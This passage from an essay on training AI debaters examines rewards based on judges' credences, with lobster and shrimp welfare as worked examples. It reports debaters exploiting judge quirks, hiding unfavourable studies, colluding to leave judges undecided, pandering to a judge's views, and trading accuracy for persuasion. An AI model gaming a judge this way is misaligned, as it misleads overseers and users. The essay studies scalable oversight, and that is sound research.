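If no answer will ever arrive, the trainer can base the payment on other judges' answers. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed asking people both for their own opinion and for a prediction of how common each opinion is. Someone who gives answer $k$ receives

$$\log_2\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k},$$

where $\bar x_k$ is the share of people who gave that answer and $\bar y_k$ is the geometric average of the predictions for it. A separate payment rewards accurate predictions. If 40% of judges say that boiling lobsters is wrong and the average prediction was 30%, each of them earns $\log_2(0.4/0.3) = 0.415$.

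This rewards honesty because a Bayesian treats their own opinion as evidence about other people's. A judge who thinks boiling is wrong will give a higher estimate of how common that opinion is than a judge who thinks boiling is acceptable. The first judge should therefore predict that the group will underestimate how common the opinion is. This reasoning works even for people who know they are in the minority.

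It also relies on strong assumptions about the judges. *Collective Revelation* explains that such results assume that personal opinions arise from independent random events whose distribution all the judges know, though the organiser needn't. Two judges with the same opinion should then make the same prediction about the others. Moral opinions probably violate this assumption, because a vegetarian with vegetarian friends and one from a family of butchers may predict very different things. Honesty is also only an equilibrium, meaning that it is a judge's best strategy if the others are honest too.

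The method has worked in simpler settings. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes surveys that asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. Claiming to recognise an invented item greatly lowered a person's score, and paying people according to their scores made them more truthful.

*Surprising Popularity*, a blog post about a related method, points out that the method could apply to the morality of abortion, since it doesn't require anyone to learn the truth later. The method goes further than rewarding honesty and treats surprisingly popular answers as more likely to be true, but there would be no way to check this on a moral question.

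To use the truth serum in a debate, the trainer would need many judges to hear the same arguments and answer both questions after each argument. The judges would also have to choose from a list, such as ten ranges of probability, instead of stating an exact credence. The truth serum is therefore probably more useful for occasionally checking whether judges are honest than for calculating every reward.

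### Judges who report after every turn

The clearest model for collecting credences during a debate is an experiment from 2023, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose. The judge stated a credence before the debate and after every round, and both debaters could see it. The judge then either stopped or paid a small penalty for another round. If $p$ is the judge's final credence in the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge continued, the judge's score was

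$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t.$$

Under a logarithmic payment, the value of another round is the expected fall in entropy, so the judge should continue only if that fall is more than 0.05 bits. Suppose the judge's probability is 0.9 and the judge thinks another round would move it to either 0.95 or 0.8. The expected fall is 0.037 bits, so the judge should stop. If the round would move it to either 0.96 or 0.7, the expected fall is 0.079 bits and the judge should continue.

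So the judge, rather than the debaters, had a reason to seek expected information gain. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the judge's final credence in that debater's answer. The two scores don't sum to a constant. They total −2 if the judge finishes at 0.5 and −3.47 if the judge finishes at 0.9, so debaters who could collude would do best by leaving the judge undecided. A trainer who wanted a zero-sum contest would have to use a different formula.

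The experiment compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is correct half the time. The judges were all people, and the debaters and consultants were either GPT-4 or people, mostly from a university debating team.

| | Human debate | Human consultancy | AI debate | AI consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judges' accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
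| Average rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Information gained per round | 0.09 bits | 0.01 bits | 0.00 bits | 0.01 bits |
| Calibration error | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Judges' average score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |

The information gained is the rise in the logarithm of the judge's credence in the correct answer, so calculating it requires an answer key. The calibration error is the average gap between how confident judges were and how often they were right. A judge who reported a credence of 0.5 at the start and stopped would have scored −1, which is better than the average score in every condition except human debate.

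Even in human debates, judges who reported at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. Judges also stopped too soon. In 33% of the debates that ended in a mistake, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after switching sides, before the debaters could respond. Requiring another round after a switch would be an easy improvement.

Judges may have had a reason to misreport their credences during the debate, although the paper argues that they had none. Only the final credence affected the score, and the debaters could see the earlier ones. A judge whose credence was 0.8 might therefore have reported 0.5 to make both sides produce more evidence. This would do little harm in the experiment, but it would distort a reward calculated from those earlier reports. To reduce the incentive to misreport, the trainer could hide the reports from the debaters and base the judge's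 payment on one report chosen at random.

For a moral debate, the trainer could copy everything except the payment for the right answer, but the results might not carry over. Judges began 91% of the debates with a credence between 0.45 and 0.55 because they knew nothing about the story, whereas few people are that neutral about abortion.

### Telling a change of mind from noise

People may give slightly different answers to the same question even when they haven't changed their minds. Suppose a judge's credence stays at 0.6 through ten uninformative speeches, but each report is 0.55 or 0.65 at random. The table compares the average rewards for these speeches with the rewards for an argument that moves a judge's credence from 0.6 to 0.8.

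| | Absolute shift | Divergence | Realised entropy reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten empty speeches | 0.500 | 0.151 bits | 0 |
| One effective argument | 0.200 | 0.132 bits | 0.249 bits |

Absolute shift and divergence reward the empty speeches more than the good argument, and the reward grows with every extra speech. Random errors cancel out on average in the realised entropy reduction, but they still make each reward less reliable. Averaging the reports of four judges with independent errors would cut the false divergence to about a quarter.

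Augenblick and Rabin provide a way to detect judges whose credences move too much. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in a credence $p_t$, and uncertainty by $u_t = p_t(1-p_t)$, which is 0.25 at a credence of 0.5 and zero at certainty. Over any period, a Bayesian's expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. This follows from the identity

$$(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2 - (u_t-u_{t+1}) = (2p_t-1)(p_t-p_{t+1}).$$

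A Bayesian expects the next credence to equal the current one on average, so the right-hand side averages zero.

For example, two judges start with a credence of 0.5 that boiling lobsters is wrong. They hear about the two studies from the drip-feeding example, each of which is three times as likely to find signs of pain if boiling is wrong as if it isn't. One judge follows Bayes' rule, while the other overreacts by counting each study as two. The table shows their credences when the first study finds signs of pain. If it doesn't, the credences are mirrored around 0.5.

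| Second study | Probability | Bayesian's credences | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Overreacting judge's credences | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 0.625 | 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 | 0.085 | 0.160 | 0.5, 0.9, 0.988 | 0.168 | 0.238 |
| Disagrees | 0.375 | 0.5, 0.75, 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.100 | 0.100 | | 0.225 | 0.149 |

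The overreacting judge's beliefs move about 50% more than the fall in uncertainty justifies. A trainer could calculate the ratio of belief movement to uncertainty reduction for each judge over many debates, and drop or retrain judges whose ratio is far from 1. Overreacting to evidence and neglecting one's earlier beliefs both raise the ratio, while underreacting and strong confirmation bias lower it. The test doesn't need an answer key, so it would work for moral questions.

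Augenblick and Rabin recommend using the test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. At 0.1 per debate, that takes about 30 debates like the example. The test also can't detect mistakes in updating from exactly 0.5, because the right-hand side of the identity is always zero there. It therefore misses the overreacting judge's jump from 0.5 to 0.9, and all the excess comes from the second study. To test a judge, the trainer needs either debates with several contributions or questions on which the judge already has an opinion.

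The probability estimates of over 3,000 forecasters predicting geopolitical events moved, on average, 20% more than they should have. Forecasters whose estimates moved unusually much on one question tended to show the same pattern on others, which suggests that a trainer could identify such people in advance. Noise alone is unlikely to explain the excess movement. In a simulation where random errors usually left reports of a 0.5 credence between 0.45 and 0.55, the excess was only 2%. Errors would have to be spread over a range nearly five times as wide to produce the forecasters' 20%.

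A bad judge can pass the test. A judge who ignores every argument passes because their movement and fall in uncertainty are both zero. The test also can't detect a judge who updates consistently from false assumptions. A judge who fails may be updating badly, or may only have wrong expectations about what the debaters will say, since the theorem assumes those expectations are accurate. If judges pass when they read ordinary evidence but fail when they listen to trained debaters, the debaters may have learned to manipulate them.

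### Judge models as substitutes

People are too slow to supply every credence that training would need. Averaging over possible contributions also requires the judge to hear each one from the same starting point, and people can't forget the arguments they have already heard. A judge model is fast enough and can be reset, but its credences are useful only if they change as a person's would.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) described how to build such a judge. GPT-4 Turbo was overconfident when asked for probabilities directly, and it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half the time. The researchers therefore trained it further on human verdicts from earlier experiments. They then measured its confidence by the probability it assigned to outputting each debater's name, which was better calibrated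 than the number it stated.

In one experiment, debaters were rewarded for each speech according to the judge model's expected confidence at the end of the debate. After this training, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate. The debaters' win rates with this judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates with GPT-4o, which hadn't received the first judge's extra training. For consultants trained without an opponent, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned to exploit quirks of the judge they trained with. Testing debaters with a second judge is an easy way to check for this problem. On moral questions, though, there are no correct answers to calibrate a judge model against, so it could only be trained to reproduce people's reported credences, including their errors.

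The most detailed comparison of human and AI judges is an October 2026 study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. It covers ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs. For each topic, the researchers wrote ten pairs of statements, each with one true and one false. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair over three rounds. The 507 human judges chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after the debate.

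| What the human judges experienced | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57.4 | 73.4 |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58.2 | 67.9 |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53.1 | 57.1 |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 62.2% | 56.3 | 71.1 |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 57.1% | 63.5 | 76.1 |
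| Debate, with a majority vote of three judges | 43.1% | 62.5% | 58.2 | 67.5 |
| Debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 58.2 | 67.5 |

The gains from debate alone and from the two kinds of voting were statistically significant. The votes came from regrouping people who had judged individually, not from a separate experiment. Discussion with other people added nothing, since those judges had reached 63.0% before they talked.

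Among the judges who saw a debate alone, about 35% of those who were initially wrong switched to the right answer, while only 11% of those who were initially right switched to the wrong one. This suggests that their accuracy didn't rise merely because it had started below the 50% that guessing would give. With a consultant, 41% of the judges who were initially wrong switched to the right answer and 44% of those who were initially right switched to the wrong one, so consultants changed many judges' minds but were about as likely to change them for the worse as for the better.

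A reward based on reported confidence would have favoured consultancy, which raised confidence by 16 points compared with 10 for debate. Still, among people who had seen a debate on the point in question, those who rated their confidence at 85 or more were right more often (75.0%) than the group as a whole (61.3%). These ratings can't go straight into the entropy formula, because a rating of zero meant "not at all confident" in the chosen statement, not certainty that it was false, so a trainer who wants credences should ask for probabilities instead.

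The AI judges, which were generally weaker than the debaters, gave mixed results on the same debates.

| AI judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant. Most of these models were still far more accurate than the people, probably because they had learned the facts in training. A debate could therefore give them little new information.

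To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers also instructed models to hold a true or false general view of each topic. Among human judges who began with a false view, debate raised accuracy from 20.0% to 44.4%. Among models assigned a false view, accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers told models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if they heard strong enough reasons, so the results may partly reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions.

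Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree on a verdict reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. But discussion among seven judges drawn from different models raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, so a panel's variety seems to matter more than its size.

When the reward is based on changes in credence, a judge model that already knows the answer is a poor substitute for a person who doesn't. The trainer should compare how far, and in which direction, the model's and the person's credences move after each argument, as well as how often the two reach the same verdict. The researchers in the October 2026 study left out subjective questions, so the study doesn't show how this comparison would turn out in ethics. They excluded those questions because a change in a judge's beliefs wouldn't necessarily mean the judge's reasoning had improved, and they plan to study those questions separately.

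## Whether a more certain judge is a better-informed judge

Even if a trainer could read a judge's credences perfectly, a reward for reducing the judge's uncertainty wouldn't depend on whether those credences were accurate. Suppose a judge starts at 0.5 on whether boiling lobsters alive is wrong. A debater earns the same 0.531 bits for moving the judge to 0.9 or to 0.1, even though one of those leaves the judge confident in the wrong answer.

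The difference between being more certain and being better informed wouldn't matter much for an ideal judge. If a judge follows Bayes' rule and has accurate expectations about the debaters, then claims the judge gives a credence of 0.9 are true nine times in ten, so confidence and accuracy rise together. The objection is about judges who fall short of this ideal, and about debaters who learn how those judges fall short.

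### Evidence chosen by the debater

Suppose a debater has read four independent studies of lobster pain. As before, each finds signs of pain with probability 0.75 if boiling is wrong and 0.25 if it isn't. Two found signs of pain and two didn't, so a judge who saw all four would stay at 0.5. The debater mentions only the two that found pain. A judge who knows that there were four studies, and that the debater reports only what helps its case, can infer that the other two didn't find pain and stay at 0.5. A naive judge, who treats the two studies as if they had been picked at random, moves to 0.9.

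The table covers every combination of results the four studies could have produced. The one-sided debater reports only the studies with the more common result, or picks one side if the studies are evenly split. The credences are for whichever answer the reported studies support.

| How the studies split | Probability | Credence if the judge sees all four | Fall in entropy | Naive judge's credence if the debater shows one side | Fall in entropy |
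|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 0.320 | 0.988 | 0.905 bits | 0.988 | 0.905 bits |
| 3 to 1 | 0.469 | 0.900 | 0.531 bits | 0.964 | 0.778 bits |
| 2 to 2 | 0.211 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.531 bits |
| Average | | 0.844 | 0.539 bits | 0.958 | 0.766 bits |

The naive judge ends up 96% confident on average but is right only 84% of the time, the same rate as a judge who saw all four studies. The one-sided debater therefore makes the judge no more accurate than an open debater would, but it receives 42% more reward.

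Kamenica and Gentzkow's argument for full disclosure assumes that the judge knows what the debater looked into and can treat silence with suspicion. It fails with a naive judge, whose uncertainty falls more when the debater hides evidence than when the debater reveals it. The most practical protection is an opponent who knows about the hidden evidence and gains by mentioning it.

### If the answer arrives

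When somebody will eventually learn the right answer, a better way to reward debaters is the *market scoring rule*, which the economist Robin Hanson designed for prediction markets. A participant who moves the market's probability for the true answer from $q$ to $p$ receives $\log_2(p/q)$, which is negative if the move lowered that probability.

Take the judge who moves from 0.6 to 0.9 on whether eating farmed shrimp is wrong. If it is wrong, the debater receives $\log_2(0.9/0.6) = 0.585$ bits. If it isn't, the debater receives $\log_2(0.1/0.4) = -2$ bits. Nobody can settle that question, but the judge can work out an expected payment at the new credence:

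$$0.9 \times 0.585 - 0.1 \times 2 = 0.326 \text{ bits}.$$

The divergence of the judge's new credence from its old one always equals the improvement in log score that the judge expects, according to its new credence, from having updated. So a trainer who rewards debaters for divergence is using the judge's own opinion of what is true to measure whether the judge became more accurate.

The result can be badly wrong if the judge has overreacted. Let $r$ be the credence that the evidence really supports. The expected payment is then

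$$D(r \,\|\, q) - D(r \,\|\, p),$$

or how far the old credence was from the right one, minus how far the new credence is from it. If the argument about shrimp really justified a credence of only 0.7, the expected payment is −0.191 bits, because the judge would have done better to stay at 0.6. The break-even point is 0.774. Below that, the argument has done harm, and the divergence reward is still 0.326 bits.

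In the example of the four studies, the market scoring rule gives the debater an average reward of 0.539 bits for showing everything and 0.356 bits for showing one side, so the debater has a reason to show everything even to a naive judge. A trainer could use the rule on factual cruxes, or on questions that have since been settled. It would apply to the judge's belief about whether shrimp feel pain, but not to the step from pain to wrongness.

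### Inaccuracy instead of uncertainty

One response is that debaters should not be rewarded for reducing uncertainty. Roche and Shogenji, in *Information and Inaccuracy*, argue that evidence can be valuable without making anyone more certain, so a fall in entropy is the wrong measure of what someone has learned. Their example has five competing hypotheses, which could equally be moral theories. One starts with a probability of 0.6 and the others with 0.1 each.

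| What the evidence does | Fall in entropy | Fall in expected inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the leader to 0.9 | 1.102 bits | 0.326 bits |
| Makes all five equally likely | −0.551 bits | 0.483 bits |
| Swaps the leader with one of the others | 0 | 1.292 bits |

When evidence overturns the leading theory only by swapping its probability with a rival's, entropy stays the same, so a debater rewarded for reducing entropy earns nothing. Roche and Shogenji point out that no sensible journal editor would prefer a paper that changed nothing to one that undercut the leading hypothesis.

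One proposal is to measure inaccuracy, which for the logarithmic rule is $-\log_2$ of the probability given to the true hypothesis. Nobody knows which hypothesis is true, so inaccuracy is averaged over all of them, weighted by their new probabilities. The same weights are used for the old beliefs, because someone who has learned the evidence can see that those beliefs were less accurate than they seemed at the time. The average inaccuracy of the old beliefs minus that of the new ones is again the divergence, so it is never negative.

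Psychologists had a version of this dispute in the 1990s. Oaksford and Chater explained people's choices in a well-known reasoning puzzle by how much each choice was expected to reduce uncertainty. Evans and Over objected that this was a poor measure of what an observation is worth, and Oaksford and Chater replied by switching to divergence. Their account needed little change, because the two measures have the same average.

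Roche and Shogenji think their account also explains why divergence is the right measure. Many other formulas for the distance between beliefs look just as sensible and can rank experiments differently. When a question has at least three possible answers, the logarithmic scoring rule is the only smooth one that rewards honesty and depends solely on the probability of the true answer. On a yes-or-no question, squared error also meets both conditions, because the probability of the true answer fixes the probability of the false one. Most proposed debates are about yes-or-no questions, so the argument supports scoring inaccuracy more strongly than it supports measuring it in bits.

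The harder problem is that the judge's new beliefs supply the weights for calculating expected inaccuracy. Roche and Shogenji conclude that updating on a new finding always reduces expected inaccuracy. That is reasonable for a scientist who has learned something true and understood it, but a judge misled by two selected studies would also calculate a 0.531-bit gain in accuracy. Measuring inaccuracy instead of uncertainty removes the penalty for making a judge less certain, but it doesn't detect when a judge is confidently wrong.

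### Confidence and accuracy among human judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested people with strong views about COVID-19 and climate change. Across both topics, people were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate after hearing two AI advisers debate than after consulting a single one.

For the COVID-19 part, the team screened 650 people and chose 68 as judges, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus and half of whom doubted it. They judged claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as one about whether homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources, and judges could question them over three rounds. When there was only one adviser, it argued for the correct answer half the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

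| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Debate, sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Single adviser, mainstream judges | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Single adviser, sceptical judges | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate's advantage was clear for the mainstream judges but not statistically significant for the sceptics. The single adviser was especially harmful when it argued for a false answer to judges who had started with the true one, about half of whom switched.

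The confidence ratings are more worrying for a reward based on certainty. Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after talking to a single adviser became 20 points more confident on average, compared with 10 points for those who were wrong both before and after a debate. A reward for reducing uncertainty would give full credit for these increases, even though the judges were still wrong.

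Rahman and colleagues also report Brier scores, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after talking to a single adviser. With a single adviser, they did worse than if they had said 50% every time, which would score 0.25. Even after debates, they would have done better by saying 70% every time, which would have scored 0.21. Debate made judges more accurate, but their confidence added nothing to what a trainer would know from their average accuracy.

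Both sides of a debate can also be wrong, and experiments that always include a true answer can't test for this. Elasky and Nakasako had debaters propose their own answers to coding and reasoning problems. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. When both debaters were wrong, the AI judges tended to endorse whichever argument sounded plausible, and reading the debate made this worse. Showing the judge only the proposed answers, without arguments, worked at least as well as either method. This is a bad sign for moral questions, where the best answer may be one that neither side was assigned.

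### Debaters on subjective questions

An experiment can compare debaters who believe what they argue with debaters who don't, even on questions without an answer key, where accuracy can't be measured. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) collected 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions of opinion, such as whether advanced AI threatens humanity. They asked four models for their views several times and in different wordings. They dropped more than half of the questions because at least one model changed its answer when the wording changed, which left 145 for the debates. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was the judge.

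The models were more persuasive when they defended their own views. This is mildly encouraging if a model's considered opinion is some guide to the right answer, and Carro and colleagues take it as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A more mundane explanation may be that the judge was rewarding agreement. The debaters and the judge probably learned from much the same text, so the judge is likely to already favor the debaters' views.

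Other results in the same experiment also count against treating the judge's verdict as a sign of understanding. When debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured whoever spoke second. GPT-5 also compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question. It rated the arguments against the model's own view as better, particularly for clarity and relevance, but those were not the arguments that won.

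The debaters also chose sides strategically. Before some of the debates, Carro and colleagues described the judge as someone likely to disagree with the model, such as a vindictive person who believed in vigilante justice. Given a choice, the models tended to take the side this person would like rather than their own, though nobody had trained them to. A reward for the realised fall in entropy, which already favours agreeing with the judge, would strengthen this tendency.

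### Persuasion by volume

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest body of evidence on how AI changes people's minds. Nearly 77,000 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with a language model that tried to persuade them of a position chosen in advance. They rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

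The best tactic was to provide information. The models moved people by 10.6 points when told to concentrate on facts and evidence, compared with 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well. Differences in the number of checkable claims per conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions, and 75% among models whose developers had trained them for general use. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) supports the same explanation. It found that limiting how much an AI could write reduced its persuasiveness to the level of skilled human persuaders, and that the number of claims accounted for much of the AI's usual advantage.

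The settings that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate, which weakens the case for a reward based on information even though people seem to respond to evidence. When told to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the combination of settings that Hackenburg and colleagues estimate would be most persuasive, the model made 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

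One part of the study comes close to rewarding changes of mind. The researchers trained a model to predict how much each possible reply would shift a participant's opinion. At every turn, the persuader drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. With openly available models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The experiment isn't a test of market making or of a divergence reward, because there was no opponent to object and the model was rewarded only for moving people in one direction. It does show that selecting for human belief change can make a model less truthful without anyone intending it.

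Checking the facts would help less than one might expect. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across the whole study, the number of false claims didn't predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. They think the falsehoods are probably a by-product of producing so much material. If so, a model restricted to true statements could be nearly as persuasive by making many that all support the same side. The four studies showed the same problem on a smaller scale. Few people seem to ask, as they should, how many claims a model could have made against a policy when it gives them 22 in favor.

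### When a good argument should leave the judge less sure

In ethics, confidence may also be the wrong goal, apart from the risk of being too confident in the wrong answer. Many people in the past were certain that slavery was acceptable, and the best thing an argument could have done was make them doubt it. Someone who has just begun to think about how we should treat animals may likewise need to become less sure before becoming better informed.

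Expected information gain already allows for results that make the judge less certain, because the debater receives the same reward even when that happens. But the reward is calculated from the judge's own probabilities, which are unreliable if the judge is dogmatic.

Suppose a judge has a credence of 0.01 that boiling lobsters alive is wrong. A debater offers the earlier study of injured lobsters, which is nine times as likely to show signs of pain if boiling is wrong. The expected gain is 0.025 bits, compared with 0.531 bits for an undecided judge. No contribution could have an expected gain above 0.081 bits for this judge, because that is all the uncertainty in the judge's credence. If the debater has an argument that would bring this judge to 0.5, the possible rewards are as follows.

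| Reward | Payment for moving the judge from 0.01 to 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 0.081 bits at most |
| Realised entropy reduction | −0.919 bits |
| Divergence | 2.329 bits |

The low expected gain is appropriate if the judge's certainty is well founded, since there is little point in debating something that is almost surely settled. But if the certainty is a prejudice, debaters have the least reason to challenge the beliefs that most need it. Divergence has the opposite fault, because it gives debaters a large reward for shaking a prejudice but an equally large one for shaking a sound belief with a bad argument.

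The expected reduction in uncertainty can also average only over results the judge has thought of. A judge who has never noticed a tension between caring about crabs and ignoring shrimp assigns no probability to being troubled by it. The objections that change moral views most are often ones the listener didn't foresee, so a formula based on the listener's expectations can't give them a value beforehand. A judge model that samples many possible arguments might do better if it can generate objections the judge can't think of.

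Debaters also have little incentive to correct a judge's false certainty. In the earlier case, three studies found pain, one didn't, and the naive judge heard only about the three. The judge's probability is 0.964, which leaves 0.222 bits of uncertainty, so the judge expects that nobody could add much. Revealing the fourth study brings the judge back to 0.9, the probability that the full evidence supports. Under realised entropy reduction, the debater who reveals it loses 0.247 bits of reward.

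### Substitutes for an answer key

If the trainer will never learn the correct answer, it could look for a property that correct beliefs usually have. The simplest candidate is that they hold up under further argument. After the debate, new debaters try to change the judge's mind, and the trainer rewards the original debaters only for changes in the judge's belief that last. Market making and scoring in hindsight both rely on this idea.

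A belief's survival through later debate is good evidence for it when the debaters can find its flaws and the judge is willing to listen. Otherwise, a belief can last for bad reasons. In one study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of the change in opinion remained a month later, although each participant had heard a one-sided case for whichever position the researchers had picked.

The next candidate is a better judge. A trainer could let an ordinary judge hear the debate, then ask someone with more time, knowledge or evidence for a credence $r$, and reward the debater with $D(r \,\|\, q) - D(r \,\|\, p)$ as if $r$ were correct. On factual questions, we can at least find out who the better judges are. In the COVID-19 debates, AI judges that imitated the participants' backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the participants themselves. In ethics, choosing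 the better judge requires a moral opinion. Moral philosophers know more arguments than most people, but nobody has a set of correct answers to show that they reach better conclusions.

Siddarth Srinivasan, Ezra Karger and Yiling Chen developed a more formal version in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023). Forecasters report their probabilities one at a time, and each can see the earlier reports. After each report, the market closes with some probability. It then uses a logarithmic rule to pay all but the last few forecasters according to how well they predicted the final report. The last forecaster has seen the most, so the final report can stand in for the truth. The paper proves that honest reporting is an equilibrium, as it is under Prelec's truth serum.

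A trainer could adapt this method by using a sequence of judges, where each judge hears some new arguments and sees the previous judge's credence. The trainer would then reward debaters according to the last judge's credence. The proof assumes that participants are Bayesians with a common prior. The method works well only if later participants have information that earlier ones lacked, so adding judges who have all heard the same speeches helps very little.

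None of these methods can correct a bias that every judge shares. For example, two of the four studies found pain and two didn't. A debater who mentions only the two that found it raises a naive judge's probability from 0.5 to 0.9. The debater's reward for this depends on who does the checking.

| Who provides the final credence | Final credence | Payment to the debater |
|---|---|---|
| The same judge | 0.9 | 0.531 bits |
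| Another naive judge who heard the same debate | 0.9 | 0.531 bits |
| A judge who has read all four studies | 0.5 | −0.737 bits |
| A judge who has read all four but dismisses any study that finds no pain | 0.9 | 0.531 bits |

Only the third judge catches the omission. The fourth has all the evidence but still approves the debater's choice, because the bias leads to the same conclusion as the missing information did. If all the available judges have that bias, no further argument changes the belief, better-informed judges confirm it, and a self-resolving market settles on it even though everyone reports honestly.

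The same thing can happen with AI judges. Elasky and colleagues warn that the judge and critic in their experiments always came from the same family of models, so they may have shared blind spots. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, panels of seven identical models discussed their verdicts after a debate. Judges in a correct minority gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in an incorrect minority adopted it only 8.6% of the time. When the seven judges were drawn from different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so discussion moved minority judges towards the truth more often than away from it.

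Variety among judges therefore seems useful, and a trainer can test any of these substitutes on factual questions before relying on it. The trainer could hide the answers to the COVID-19 claims, reward debaters according to a later judge's credence, and measure how often this still rewarded confident errors. For moral questions, the trainer would still have to guess which differences between judges matter. A panel drawn from several religions, political parties and model families might still share a bias about whether eating shrimp is wrong, for instance because all its human members grew up eating them.
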